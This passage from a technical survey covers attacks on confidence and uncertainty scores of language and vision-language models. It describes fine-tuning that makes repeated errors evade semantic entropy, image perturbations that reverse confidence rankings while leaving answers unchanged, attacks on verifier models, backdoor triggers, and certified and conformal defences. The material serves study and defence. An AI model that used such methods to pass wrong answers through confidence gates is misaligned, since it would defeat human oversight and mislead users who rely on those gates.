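| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.8% | 51.8% | 58.8% | 0.732 | 0.805 | 0.807 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 8.5 points. Diversity doesn't seem to be the cause, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same task lowered accuracy even more. Preference training kept accuracy the same or raised it slightly. The Qwen result is the closest to an answer-preserving change, because the score changed clearly while accuracy stayed the same, but equal accuracy doesn't prove that each answer was the same.

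An attacker could train the model by rewarding near copies instead of variety, so that it repeated its mistakes more consistently and semantic entropy detected fewer of them. This attack would need no trigger and might look like an ordinary attempt to make a model more reliable. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Biéchy's account of reinforcement learning suggests that normal training already tends to have the same effect by accident.

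Even the benign version raised semantic entropy on true answers too, so an operator who installed the fine-tuned model without changing the confidence gate's threshold would reject more of them. On open-ended questions with several valid answers, the extra variety also led the grouping model to split correct answers into separate groups, which made them look doubtful.

### Mistakes that repeat without an attacker

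Semantic entropy measures how concentrated a model's answers are, not how likely they are to be right. If a model gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time, ten samples will all agree on it about four times out of five, and the semantic entropy will then be zero. A correct answer that the model gives consistently can get the same score.

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the questions on which all samples agreed had wrong answers. Semantic entropy is zero whenever all samples agree, so its AUROC on these questions is 0.5. The paper's alternative measure uses the logits directly, which keeps the information about their overall size that the softmax discards. Its AUROC on the same questions was 0.59 to 0.67, so the logits hold a little information about these errors.

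Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated repeated errors from other errors, counting an error as repeated if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. They tested how well several scores distinguished correct answers from each kind of error on two question sets, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

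| Score | Errors that vary between samples | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same with a probe of a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy went from one of the best-performing scores to the worst. This drop is partly due to the test's design, because the researchers selected repeated errors on which the samples agreed, and these look almost as certain as a correct answer can. But the other scores also did worse, including a probe that reads the model's internal activations, so these errors really are harder to tell from correct answers.

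Larger models don't solve the problem. On science questions, Tan's group found that as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while errors repeated across samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. Agreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of the mistakes that larger models make. Pawar and colleagues found the same pattern in more recent models. Across seven tasks, all samples formed a single group on 39% to 99% of the questions with false answers. The highest figure, for the financial summaries, is partly due to the coarse grouping.

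Long answers add another source of false agreement. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied texts in which a model makes many factual claims. Semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the model's first false claim, although there were nearly four times as many of the former. After a false statement, the model's sampled continuations agree because they share the same false premise. A false statement planted in a document could presumably create agreement in the same way, but it would also change the answer.

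An attacker who wants wrong answers to pass a gate doesn't need to change errors that the model repeats in every sample, because their semantic entropy is already zero. An attack that reduces variation between samples helps only with errors that vary, which semantic entropy would otherwise catch. An attacker who wants to make correct answers look uncertain has more room, since many of them also start at zero entropy, which can only increase.

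A second model can help with both kinds of error because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made the same mistake every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake on only 9.6%. Tan and colleagues used this difference by giving the first model's answer to a second model and training a probe on the second model's activations. The last row of the table shows the results. They didn't test this method against an attacker, who could give both models the same altered prompt.

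## An image change that reverses confidence and leaves the answer identical

In most of the attacks on language models described so far, some answers changed along with the confidence, or the researchers compared only total accuracy before and after. In August 2026, Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked vision-language models by altering the picture, and kept only the altered pictures that left every character of the answer unchanged. The attack still made the models' confidence scores rank wrong answers above right ones, in many cases almost without exception.

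*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studies gates on such models for questions about radiographs and pathology slides. A hospital could use a gate to accept an answer without human review if its score cleared a threshold.

### What the attacker may change

The attacker has the model's weights and can alter the picture, but not the question or the model. The attacker can change each colour value by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, about six times the limit in Galil and El-Yaniv's white-box tests on classifiers. Every altered picture is saved as an ordinary file, so rounding doesn't undo the attack. By a standard measure of visual similarity, the change is about as large as trimming two pixels and resizing, and a careful viewer could see it in a minority of pictures.

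Random noise has the opposite effect from a calculated change like this. *Linking Perception Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) reports that as noise increases, accuracy falls sharply while average confidence stays almost level.

For a picture $x$ with confidence $c(x)$, let $F(x)$ be the set of pictures within the limit that give exactly the same answer, including $x$ itself. The attacker can do most damage to the ranking by giving each picture the score

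$$v(x) = \begin{cases} \min_{x' \in F(x)} c(x') & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \max_{x' \in F(x)} c(x') & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

No other choice within $F(x)$ gives a lower AUROC, because lowering a right answer's score or raising a wrong one's never improves the ranking. In practice, the attacker follows gradients and only approximates these extremes. The search may pass through images that change the answer but returns only images that keep it.

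A final check with greedy decoding confirmed that the answer was identical for 11,959 of 12,000 pictures, and the researchers excluded the other 41. When the search found no usable picture that moved the score in the harmful direction, they kept the original score in the results, which makes the attack look weaker.

### Seven scores and four models

Six of the seven scores use the model's internal activations. A gate might use them because they often predict correctness better than the output does. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a probe beat output confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons.

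| Score | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Token probability | The probabilities of the answer's tokens |
| P(IK), for "I know" | A probe of the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model answers |
| SAPLMA | A probe of the activations at the last token of the answer |
| CCPS | How stable the answer is when someone disturbs the activations |
| CCPS-D | A version of CCPS that an attacker can compute gradients through |
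| FULL | A combination of the individual scores |
| COUPLED | A probe tied to the directions in the activations that decide which answer token wins |

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) developed CCPS for text models in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*. They shift the activations behind each answer token in the direction that makes that token less likely. A small classifier then uses the changes in the output, including how large a shift it takes before another token becomes the most likely, to estimate whether the answer is right.

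The seven scores overlap because CCPS-D is a variant of CCPS and FULL combines other scores, so their results are not seven independent confirmations.

The models were InternVL3.5 (2 billion parameters), Molmo2 (4 billion), LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). The question sets GQA and VQAv2 contain varied questions about photographs. POPE, which comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), contains only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chair is in the picture. For each combination of model and question set, the researchers took 500 right answers and 500 wrong ones. An AI judge graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 99% of a sample of 300.

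### How far the ranking reversed

The table gives AUROCs. The first two numeric columns are medians over the seven scores. The last is a median over only P(IK) and SAPLMA, for an attacker who doesn't know which answers are right.

| Model | Questions | No attack | Attacker knows the right answers | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | GQA | 0.797 | 0.016 | 0.291 |
| InternVL3.5 | VQAv2 | 0.724 | 0.015 | 0.391 |
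| InternVL3.5 | POPE | 0.779 | 0.000 | 0.308 |
| Molmo2 | GQA | 0.780 | 0.009 | 0.353 |
| Molmo2 | VQAv2 | 0.787 | 0.039 | 0.367 |
| Molmo2 | POPE | 0.795 | 0.000 | 0.287 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | GQA | 0.828 | 0.007 | 0.327 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | VQAv2 | 0.758 | 0.020 | 0.354 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | POPE | 0.745 | 0.000 | 0.304 |
| Gemma 3 | GQA | 0.745 | 0.060 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 | VQAv2 | 0.774 | 0.086 | 0.435 |
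| Gemma 3 | POPE | 0.733 | 0.008 | 0.362 |

Before the attack, the median AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, so the scores were useful but far from perfect. An attacker who knew the right answers lowered the median AUROC to 0.09 or less in every combination. Of the 84 results for individual scores, 83 fell below 0.5. The exception was COUPLED for Molmo on POPE, which fell from 0.671 to 0.520 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.557). Two further runs with new questions gave similar results.

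These figures are an upper bound on the damage, partly because of the attacker's knowledge. The search also produces several usable images for each question, and the worst case uses the one that harms the ranking most.

The attacker without the right answers lowers scores that started high and raises scores that started low. All 24 results for this attacker were below 0.5, ranging from 0.26 to 0.46. A simple model shows why they aren't closer to zero. Suppose the attacker pushes a share $g$ of the right answers down and the same share of the wrong answers up, and pushes the rest the wrong way. If every raised score ends above every lowered one, and the order within each group is random, then

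$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-g)^2 + g(1-g) = 1 - g$$

An attacker who pushes 70% of answers in the harmful direction would get 0.30. In this model, the measured results correspond to pushing 54% to 74% of answers that way, which is plausible for an attacker guided by scores of this quality.

This test left out the other five scores because they had no separate set of questions for deciding what counts as a high score. Khanmohammadi and colleagues regard that as a limit of their evaluation, not of the attack. The attacker in this test still has the model's weights.

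To measure the effect on a gate, the researchers set a threshold on FULL that accepted 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. An attack aimed at token probability switched up to 84.8% of wrong answers from rejected to accepted. An attack aimed at FULL itself made the accepted answers less accurate than all answers taken together, in all twelve combinations.

### Pairs that share an answer

AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one, so it is an average over pairs. Some pairs share the same answer, such as two pictures for which the model says "yes", rightly in one case and wrongly in the other. If $w$ is the share of such pairs, then

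$$\mathrm{AUROC} = w\,A_{\text{same}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

where $A_{\text{same}}$ is the AUROC among pairs that share an answer and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC among pairs that don't. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions:

| Answer | Correct? | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Right | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| No | Right | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Yes | Wrong | 0.60 | 0.62 |
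| No | Wrong | 0.80 | 0.85 |

There are four pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In two of them, both answers are the same, so $w = 0.5$. Before the attack, the right answer scores higher in the "yes" pair and in both pairs with different answers, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. After the attack, the right answer still scores slightly higher in the "yes" pair but scores lower in the other three, so the AUROC falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25.

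When a pair shares an answer, any difference in confidence must come from the picture, the question or the model's internal state, rather than the answer's wording. On unaltered pictures, the seven scores had an average AUROC of 0.70 to 0.81 on these pairs, so they contained information beyond the answer. With one altered picture per question, chosen without the worst-case selection, the averages fell to between 0.07 and 0.25.

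The attacker can rank a wrong answer above a right one if the wrong answer's highest reachable score exceeds the right answer's lowest. Suppose the attacker can move the score of a right "yes" anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9 and the score of a wrong "yes" anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. The attacker can then reverse the pair by moving the right answer to 0.4 and the wrong one to 0.7. If the right answer's score can't fall below 0.8, no reversal is possible, because the wrong answer can't rise above 0.7.

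The one result above 0.5, for COUPLED on Molmo, is an example of this. About half of all pairs on POPE share an answer for both InternVL and Molmo. With COUPLED on InternVL, the two ranges overlapped in 99.8% of those pairs, and $A_{\text{same}}$ fell to 0.002. On Molmo they overlapped in only 35.9%, and $A_{\text{same}}$ stayed at 0.567. With $w = 0.525$ and $A_{\text{cross}} = 0.467$, Molmo's total is 0.525 × 0.567 + 0.475 × 0.467, or 0.520.

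On GQA and VQAv2, at most 7% of pairs share an answer, so nearly all of the reversal there comes from pairs with different answers. Molmo's ranges for COUPLED also overlapped little on those questions, but its AUROC still fell to 0.29 and 0.25.

The formula holds for any set of scores, so it shows where the damage occurs but not why. For Molmo on POPE, the other six scores had the same share of matching answers as COUPLED but still fell to 0.000. COUPLED differed because it hardly moved, shifting by an average of 0.027, compared with 0.322 for P(IK). One likely reason is that COUPLED depends on the directions that decide the answer, which the attacker has to leave almost unchanged. That can't be the whole explanation, because COUPLED shifted by 0.325 on InternVL.

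### Holding the other tokens in place too

Under greedy decoding, the answer stays identical as long as the most likely token at each position stays the same. The attacker can still change that token's margin over the others and all the other tokens' probabilities, and the unrestricted attack moved these distributions by as much as 2.6 nats. The reversal in confidence might therefore come from changes in the output distributions that don't appear in the answer.

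To test this, Khanmohammadi and colleagues limited the KL divergence between the altered and original distributions at every position of the answer. The KL divergence also appears in the loss of Zeng's trigger attack. A limit of 0.2 nats is not very tight. With only two possible tokens, it lets the leading token's probability fall from 0.90 to about 0.62, while a limit of 0.05 nats lets it fall to about 0.78.

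The share of the reversal that survives is the fall in AUROC with the limit divided by the fall without it. For InternVL on GQA, SAPLMA's AUROC fell from 0.810 to 0.017 without a limit and to 0.430 with a limit of 0.2 nats, so the share is 0.380/0.793, or 48%. The next table averages SAPLMA's results over the three question sets. Its second column shows how far the distribution moves when harmless noise changes the picture's colour values by one step.

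| Model | Shift from harmless noise (nats) | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, limit 0.2 | AUROC, limit 0.05 | Reversal surviving at 0.2 | Reversal surviving at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.009 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 55% | 22% |
| Molmo2 | 0.004 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 50% | 23% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 53% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.114 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 88% | 75% |

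At 0.2 nats, an average of 62% of the reversal survived for SAPLMA, and its AUROC was below 0.5 in all twelve combinations. For P(IK), the only other score in this test, 69% survived. At 0.05 nats, the figure for SAPLMA was 36%.

Gemma provides the best evidence that confidence can change separately from the output. Its distribution is so sensitive that harmless noise shifts it by more than half the 0.2-nat limit. Under that limit, answers sampled from Gemma during the attack differed from the original samples no more than two batches of original samples differ from each other, but 83% to 93% of the confidence reversal remained.

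The other three models support a weaker conclusion. For them, a limit of 0.2 nats still allowed a shift 22 to 68 times that from harmless noise. At 0.05 nats, eight of their nine AUROCs were back above 0.5, so much of the reversal evidently depended on changes to the less likely tokens or to the leading token's margin. The tests with these limits also used only 100 to 150 questions per combination.

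A separate control kept the leading token's margin close to its original size. Among the images that the attack affected, SAPLMA's AUROC still fell below 0.5 in ten of twelve combinations. The two exceptions, both for Molmo, were 0.559 and 0.513.

Probes read activations, which can change a good deal while the output stays the same, so probe scores can change separately. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in one other model. Altered pictures shifted its internal representation but often left the caption almost unchanged. Khanmohammadi and colleagues also left the picture unaltered and added the attack's typical shift directly to the activations, as in activation steering. This lowered the SAPLMA score by 0.15 to 0.51, far more than a random shift of the same size did.

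### Probes trained to resist

If ordinary probes are easy to fool, a defender might train one on attacked pictures. The researchers did this with a loss that has two parts. The first penalises wrong predictions of whether an answer is right. The second penalises the largest change that any answer-preserving alteration causes in the probe's output $s$:

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \beta \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x' \in A_i} \bigl|s(x') - s(x_i)\bigr|$$

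Here $A_i$ is a set of altered versions of image $x_i$ that leave the answer unchanged. The researchers updated this set as the probe trained. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability. After training, they attacked each probe again. The table shows the AUROC before and after the attack for four of the twelve combinations.

| Weight on stability | Gemma 3, POPE | LLaVA-OneVision, POPE | Gemma 3, VQAv2 | InternVL3.5, GQA |
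|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 0.3$ | 0.865 → 0.061 | 0.818 → 0.290 | 0.706 → 0.238 | 0.643 → 0.198 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.862 → 0.059 | 0.828 → 0.194 | 0.724 → 0.359 | 0.640 → 0.250 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 0.829 → 0.103 | 0.827 → 0.190 | 0.713 → 0.540 | 0.624 → 0.205 |
| $\beta = 10$ | 0.629 → 0.385 | 0.768 → 0.544 | 0.670 → 0.537 | 0.607 → 0.215 |

The general pattern is clearest for Gemma on POPE. The probe became more robust only as it lost most of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the attack still pushed its score below 0.5.

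Before the experiment, the researchers decided that a successful probe would need an AUROC above 0.55 under attack, which is only slightly better than chance, and a clean AUROC higher than the answer's wording alone could give. No probe met both requirements. The probe for LLaVA on POPE came closest, with an average AUROC over three training runs of 0.755 before the attack and 0.536 after it.

A plausible cause of the trade-off is that a probe can't change the activations it reads. If the attack moves them along the directions that carry information about correctness, the probe can keep its output steady only by ignoring those directions. An earlier probe that used only the directions the attack moved least also lost its usefulness. A score that doesn't use the image at all is immune to this attack but weak. Ranking answers by how often the same wording is right gives an AUROC of only 0.50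 to 0.68.

Making the probe more robust hurt its performance on unaltered pictures more in some combinations than in others. For Gemma on VQAv2, raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 3 lifted the attacked AUROC from 0.238 to 0.540 with no loss on unaltered pictures, although an ordinary SAPLMA probe had started higher, at 0.783. In eleven of the twelve combinations, the attack used in training was weaker than the one used in testing, so a probe trained against a stronger attack might do somewhat better. The researchers didn't try retraining the part of the model that processes the picture.

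Simpler defences that alter the picture had their own drawbacks. After strong JPEG compression, the attacker could still move P(IK) over 38% to 76% of the original range, and the compression changed 3% to 36% of the model's answers. Another defence averages the score over copies of the picture with random noise. For LLaVA on GQA, it seemed to work against pictures made to attack the undefended score, with an AUROC of 0.784, but an attacker who took the noise into account brought the AUROC down to 0.200. The researchers ran this stronger attack only on LLaVA and InternVL.

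### Asking a second model

Tan's group used a second model to catch errors that the first one repeats. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether such a second model, the verifier, can also withstand an attacker. The verifier receives the image, the question and the first model's answer, and judges whether the answer is right. They tried twelve pairings of the four models and gave the attacker increasing access to the verifier. The first model's answer stayed the same throughout. The table gives the verifier's average AUROC.

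| Attacker's access to the verifier | All 12 pairs | 9 pairs with exact gradients |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 | 0.688 |
| None (pictures made to attack the first model) | 0.571 | 0.589 |
| Sees only its yes-or-no verdicts | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Sees its scores | 0.480 | 0.496 |
| Has its weights | 0.287 | 0.223 |

Against an attacker with no access, the verifier's AUROC was 0.571, far higher than the roughly 0.05 for an internal score of the first model on the same pictures. Without an attack, however, the verifier's AUROC was 0.655, lower than the median AUROC of the first model's own scores in every combination. An operator who switched to a verifier would give up some accuracy on ordinary pictures to gain this protection.

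The protection disappeared as the attacker gained more access to the verifier. An attacker who could see the verifier's scores and send up to 600 queries brought the average below 0.5, and one who had its weights could reverse its ranking. Seeing only verdicts seems to have helped the attacker less than having no access at all, but the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison is also uneven, because the attacker with no access already had pictures optimised against the first model and used the right answers to choose the most harmful ones.

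The average over all twelve pairs also includes some weak tests. In the three pairs that used Molmo as the verifier, the attacker's gradients didn't exactly match the verifier's actual computation. The AUROC for one of those pairs fell only from 0.754 to 0.744, and the other two verifiers were no better than guessing even without an attack. In the remaining nine pairs, full access lowered the AUROC to between 0.06 and 0.35.

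Answers were harder to attack when the verifier's confidence was very high. When an attacker had only yes-or-no feedback in the strongest pair, the verdicts it couldn't flip had started an average of 0.335 from the verifier's decision boundary, compared with 0.047 for those it flipped. So a good verifier with private weights and hidden scores would offer some protection, although an attacker might guess which public model it is.

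### Longer answers

Most answers in the main tests are only a few tokens long. To test longer ones, the researchers prompted three of the models to reason, which produced answers with median lengths of 77 to 97 tokens. Molmo writes fairly long answers by default, with a median of about 25 tokens. When every answer is different, the attacker can succeed only by reversing pairs with different answers.

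| Model | Token probability | P(IK) | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 0.515 → 0.082 | 0.672 → 0.621 | 0.666 → 0.621 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.552 → 0.351 | 0.702 → 0.624 | 0.618 → 0.580 |
| Molmo2 | 0.540 → 0.184 | 0.676 → 0.430 | 0.615 → 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.627 → 0.331 | 0.667 → 0.380 | 0.603 → 0.396 |

The attack still reversed both probes on Molmo and Gemma, though much less completely than on short answers. The probes got only slightly worse on InternVL and LLaVA. Token probability failed on all four models, but on three of them it had been barely better than guessing before the attack.

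Khanmohammadi and colleagues couldn't explain why two models resisted, and four models are too few to settle the question. Model size and answer length don't account for it, and neither does how well the activations at the end of the answer predict correctness. They also rule out the difficulty of keeping the answer fixed, because only about 3% of the attack's steps kept it fixed in any of the models. But their figures don't fully rule it out. For each question and direction, the search rejected an average of 12 and 16 candidate pictures on the two resistant models, compared with 8 and 10 on the others. Still, having to keep the answer fixed didn't stop the attacker from reversing InternVL's token-probability scores.

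### What the attack depends on

The attacker needs the weights of the model that gives the answer, so the results apply most directly to open models. Images made to attack one model lowered the AUROC of token probability by 0.44 to 0.76 on that model, but by at most 0.05 on any other. This test used only images made to attack Gemma and LLaVA, so transfer from the other two models remains unmeasured.

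The attacker also has to compute a new alteration for each picture. In tests, a single fixed pattern added to every picture did about as much damage as random noise of the same size, with AUROC differing by at most 0.024.

The study didn't target scores that compare several answers. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Huy, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such score, which slightly alters the picture several times, groups the resulting answers by meaning and measures how far they spread. With Gemma, the sampled answers hardly changed under the 0.2-nat limit while the probe's ranking reversed, which suggests that scores based on repeated answers could be harder to change than probe scores. Without that limit, an attacker can shift the token probabilities much further, which could also change how often the samples agree.

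## Guarantees against confidence attacks, and detectors of hidden triggers

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' attack on vision-language models defeated a defence that averaged scores over noisy copies of an image, once the attacker accounted for the noise. Their adversarially trained probes also failed against a new attack. Any defence tested only against known attacks may fail against new ones in this way. A certificate avoids this risk because its bound holds for every allowed change to the input. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) extends certificates for image classifiers from their labels to their calibration.

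They first tested their attack on ImageNet. With changes of at most 2 of the 255 colour steps, its most damaging version raised a ResNet50's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472 without changing any predicted label. For an adversarially trained network, the error rose from 0.090 to 0.135.

### Bounding confidence with noise

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's output with an average. The operator makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, and averages the classifier's probabilities over the copies. A small change to the picture has little effect on this average, because the original could also have produced most of the noisy copies of the altered picture. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker moves the picture by a distance of at most $R$ (the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values). If the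 smoothed confidence was $z$, the new value $z'$ satisfies

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) - \frac{R}{\sigma}\right) \le z' \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(z) + \frac{R}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(v)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $v$. With $z = 0.90$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a change of length 0.25 can lower confidence to 0.78 or raise it to 0.96. A change of length 1 can lower it to 0.24 or raise it almost to 1, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

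A similar formula protects the label. If the network assigns 90% of the noisy copies to one class and no more than 10% to any other, no change shorter than $1.28\sigma$ can alter the majority vote. Neither proof depends on the network's design. However, the operator has to estimate the averages, and Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture to do so.

The bound could also protect a confidence gate, although they didn't test this. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the operator wants to accept only answers that would have passed on the unaltered picture. With $R/\sigma = 0.5$, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 0.91. The higher threshold would stop false confidence within the radius, but would also reject unattacked answers that score between 0.80 and 0.91 and make false doubt easier to create.

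The certified distances are short compared with those allowed in published attacks. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 2 steps moves the picture by about 3.0, the largest radius Emde's group used for ImageNet. Khanmohammadi's attack can change each value by up to 8 steps, which would move a picture of that size by up to 12.2. At that distance, bounds of this kind guarantee almost nothing.

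### The worst case over a test set

The worst case is easiest to find for the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose the certificate fixes every label and keeps the confidence of answer $n$ between $l_n$ and $u_n$. The attacker does most damage by moving every right answer to its lower bound and every wrong answer to its upper bound, so over $N$ answers the certified Brier score is

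$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{n \text{ right}} (1 - l_n)^2 + \sum_{n \text{ wrong}} u_n^2\right)$$

For example, a right answer might have a confidence of 0.90, with bounds of 0.60 and 0.95, and a wrong answer a confidence of 0.50, with bounds of 0.30 and 0.80. Without an attack, the Brier score is (0.01 + 0.25)/2 = 0.13. In the worst case, the right answer's confidence falls to 0.60 and the wrong answer's rises to 0.80, which gives a score of (0.16 + 0.64)/2 = 0.40. The wrong answer then has the higher confidence, so these bounds can't rule out a reversed ranking.

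At a radius of 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about double the unattacked score for models smoothed with little noise and less than 50% higher for those smoothed with heavy noise. More noise tightens the bounds but worsens predictions at small radii. The results cover only pictures whose label is certified not to change at the same radius.

The worst expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to find, because the errors on right and wrong answers in the same bin partly cancel. Suppose the wrong answer's upper bound were 0.65 instead of 0.80. The Brier score is worst when the right answer has confidence 0.60 and the wrong answer 0.65. With ten equal bins, both fall in the same bin, which has an average confidence of 0.625 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE is only 0.125. Lowering the wrong answer's confidence to 0.59 moves it to another bin and raises the ECE to 0.495.

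Emde's group therefore tre the certified calibration error, the largest ECE that any allowed change could cause, as an assignment problem. A numerical solver chooses a bin for each answer and a confidence that fits both the bin and the certified bounds. It found errors up to about 0.2 higher than a gradient-based search did. But the solver can stop short of the true maximum, so its result is an estimate of the worst case, not a guarantee. A cruder bound is guaranteed to hold. The ECE never exceeds the average worst-case gap, because gaps within a bin can only cancel. In the first example, that average is (0.40 + 0.80)/2 = 0.60.

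They also trained networks on these worst cases, a method called adversarial calibration training. Each step looks for the image changes that most worsen either the Brier score or the estimated calibration error, then trains the network to predict the right labels on the changed images. The table compares this method with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using models close to the best certified accuracy at each radius.

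| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst-case ECE, ordinary adversarial training | Trained on Brier attacks | Trained on ECE attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.109 | 0.100 | 0.101 |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.278 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.493 | 0.413 | 0.422 |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.564 | 0.521 | 0.471 |

The new training helped noticeably at the two larger radii. The comparison favored it, because the researchers tried 16 settings for each starting model and reported the best results, but further ordinary adversarial training still couldn't match it. On ImageNet the effect was only 1–2%. Even the best model at radius 1 could have an ECE of 0.47 under attack, so the guarantee is still weak.

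### Prediction sets that keep the right answer

Conformal prediction, which Zeng's group used to score their trigger attack, comes with a guarantee. If $C(x)$ is the set of options that reach the cutoff for a new question $x$, $y$ is the right answer and $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate, then

$$\Pr[\,y \in C(x)\,] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 calibration questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest score among their right answers. If the new question comes from the same source, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below the cutoff at most 10% of the time, however poor the model is. Coverage is the rate at which sets contain the right answer, and it is guaranteed on average, not for any particular question.

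An attack makes new questions unlike the calibration questions, so the coverage guarantee no longer holds. The effect depends on whether the attack lowers or raises the model's confidence. Lowering it spreads probability over more options, which enlarges the prediction sets and tends to keep the right answer in them. Measured coverage can then be perfect even though the sets are too large to be useful. Raising the model's confidence can reduce coverage. Suppose an option needs a probability of at least 0.15 to be included in the set, and the model gives a wrong answer 0.65 and the right one 0.20. If the attack lowers the right answer's probability to 0.09, the set no longer includes it, although the model's top answer is unchanged.

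An attacker who leaves answers unchanged can only lower coverage to a limited extent. The most probable of $K$ options always has a probability of at least $1/K$. If the cutoff is no higher than that, a correct answer that stays on top also stays in the prediction set, so coverage can't fall below the model's accuracy.

Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to altered inputs by allowing for the largest change an attacker could cause. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes an early method that smooths the scores with noise and relaxes the threshold by that amount. In the example, with smoothed probabilities and $R/\sigma = 0.5$, the cutoff would fall from 0.15 to 0.06. The right answer, at 0.09, would then stay in the set, but so would low-probability options on ordinary questions.

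Much of the later work reduces this computation. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, record only whether each noisy copy's score passes a threshold, which allows tighter estimates. Their method needs about 150 noisy copies per CIFAR-10 picture, compared with around 10,000 for earlier methods. On ImageNet, with 2,000 copies and a coverage target of 90%, the previous best method put every class in the prediction set. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the number of copies to one, with a guarantee that averages over the random noise. All of these methods protect coverage, but none stops an attacker from creating false doubt by making the sets larger.

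### Poisoned training and calibration data

*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) calls a prediction set coverage reliable if an attacker can't remove an option from it, and size reliable if an attacker can't add one. The attacker can insert, delete or relabel examples in the training or calibration data. The defence divides the data into parts so each poisoned example affects only one part. Separate classifiers vote on the score, and an option enters the final set only if enough separately calibrated sets contain it.

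The defence worked well on CIFAR-10 when only the calibration data could be poisoned. With 1,000 calibration images split into 22 parts, it guaranteed that over 93% of the prediction sets were coverage reliable against four poisoned images and over 87% were size reliable against 15. The defence was much weaker against poisoned training data. With 100 classifiers, it could guarantee coverage reliability against four poisoned examples for only about 34% of the sets, and the average set grew to 3.18 classes out of ten.

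This protection wouldn't cover Zeng's backdoor, because the attacker chooses the whole fine-tuning set and the loss. Scholten and Günnemann point out that poisoned training alone can't break average coverage if the calibration and test questions still come from the same source, because the operator calibrates the already poisoned model. If a trigger appears only after calibration, the calibration and test questions no longer come from the same source.

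A change to the model can push coverage below its target even when it isn't an attack. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested language models whose deployed version differed from the calibrated one. In one test of a small Qwen model with a coverage target of 70%, coverage averaged 10.8 points above the target but was 9.9 points below it for the worst mismatch.

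### What carries over to text

The logic of smoothing doesn't depend on pictures, but text needs another kind of noise. Suppose the operator deletes each token of a prompt with probability $d$ and averages the model's confidence over many such copies. If an attacker inserts $r$ tokens, all of them disappear with probability $d^r$, and what remains is then exactly a noisy copy of the original prompt. The smoothed confidence therefore satisfies

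$$d^r z \;\le\; z' \;\le\; d^r z + (1 - d^r)$$

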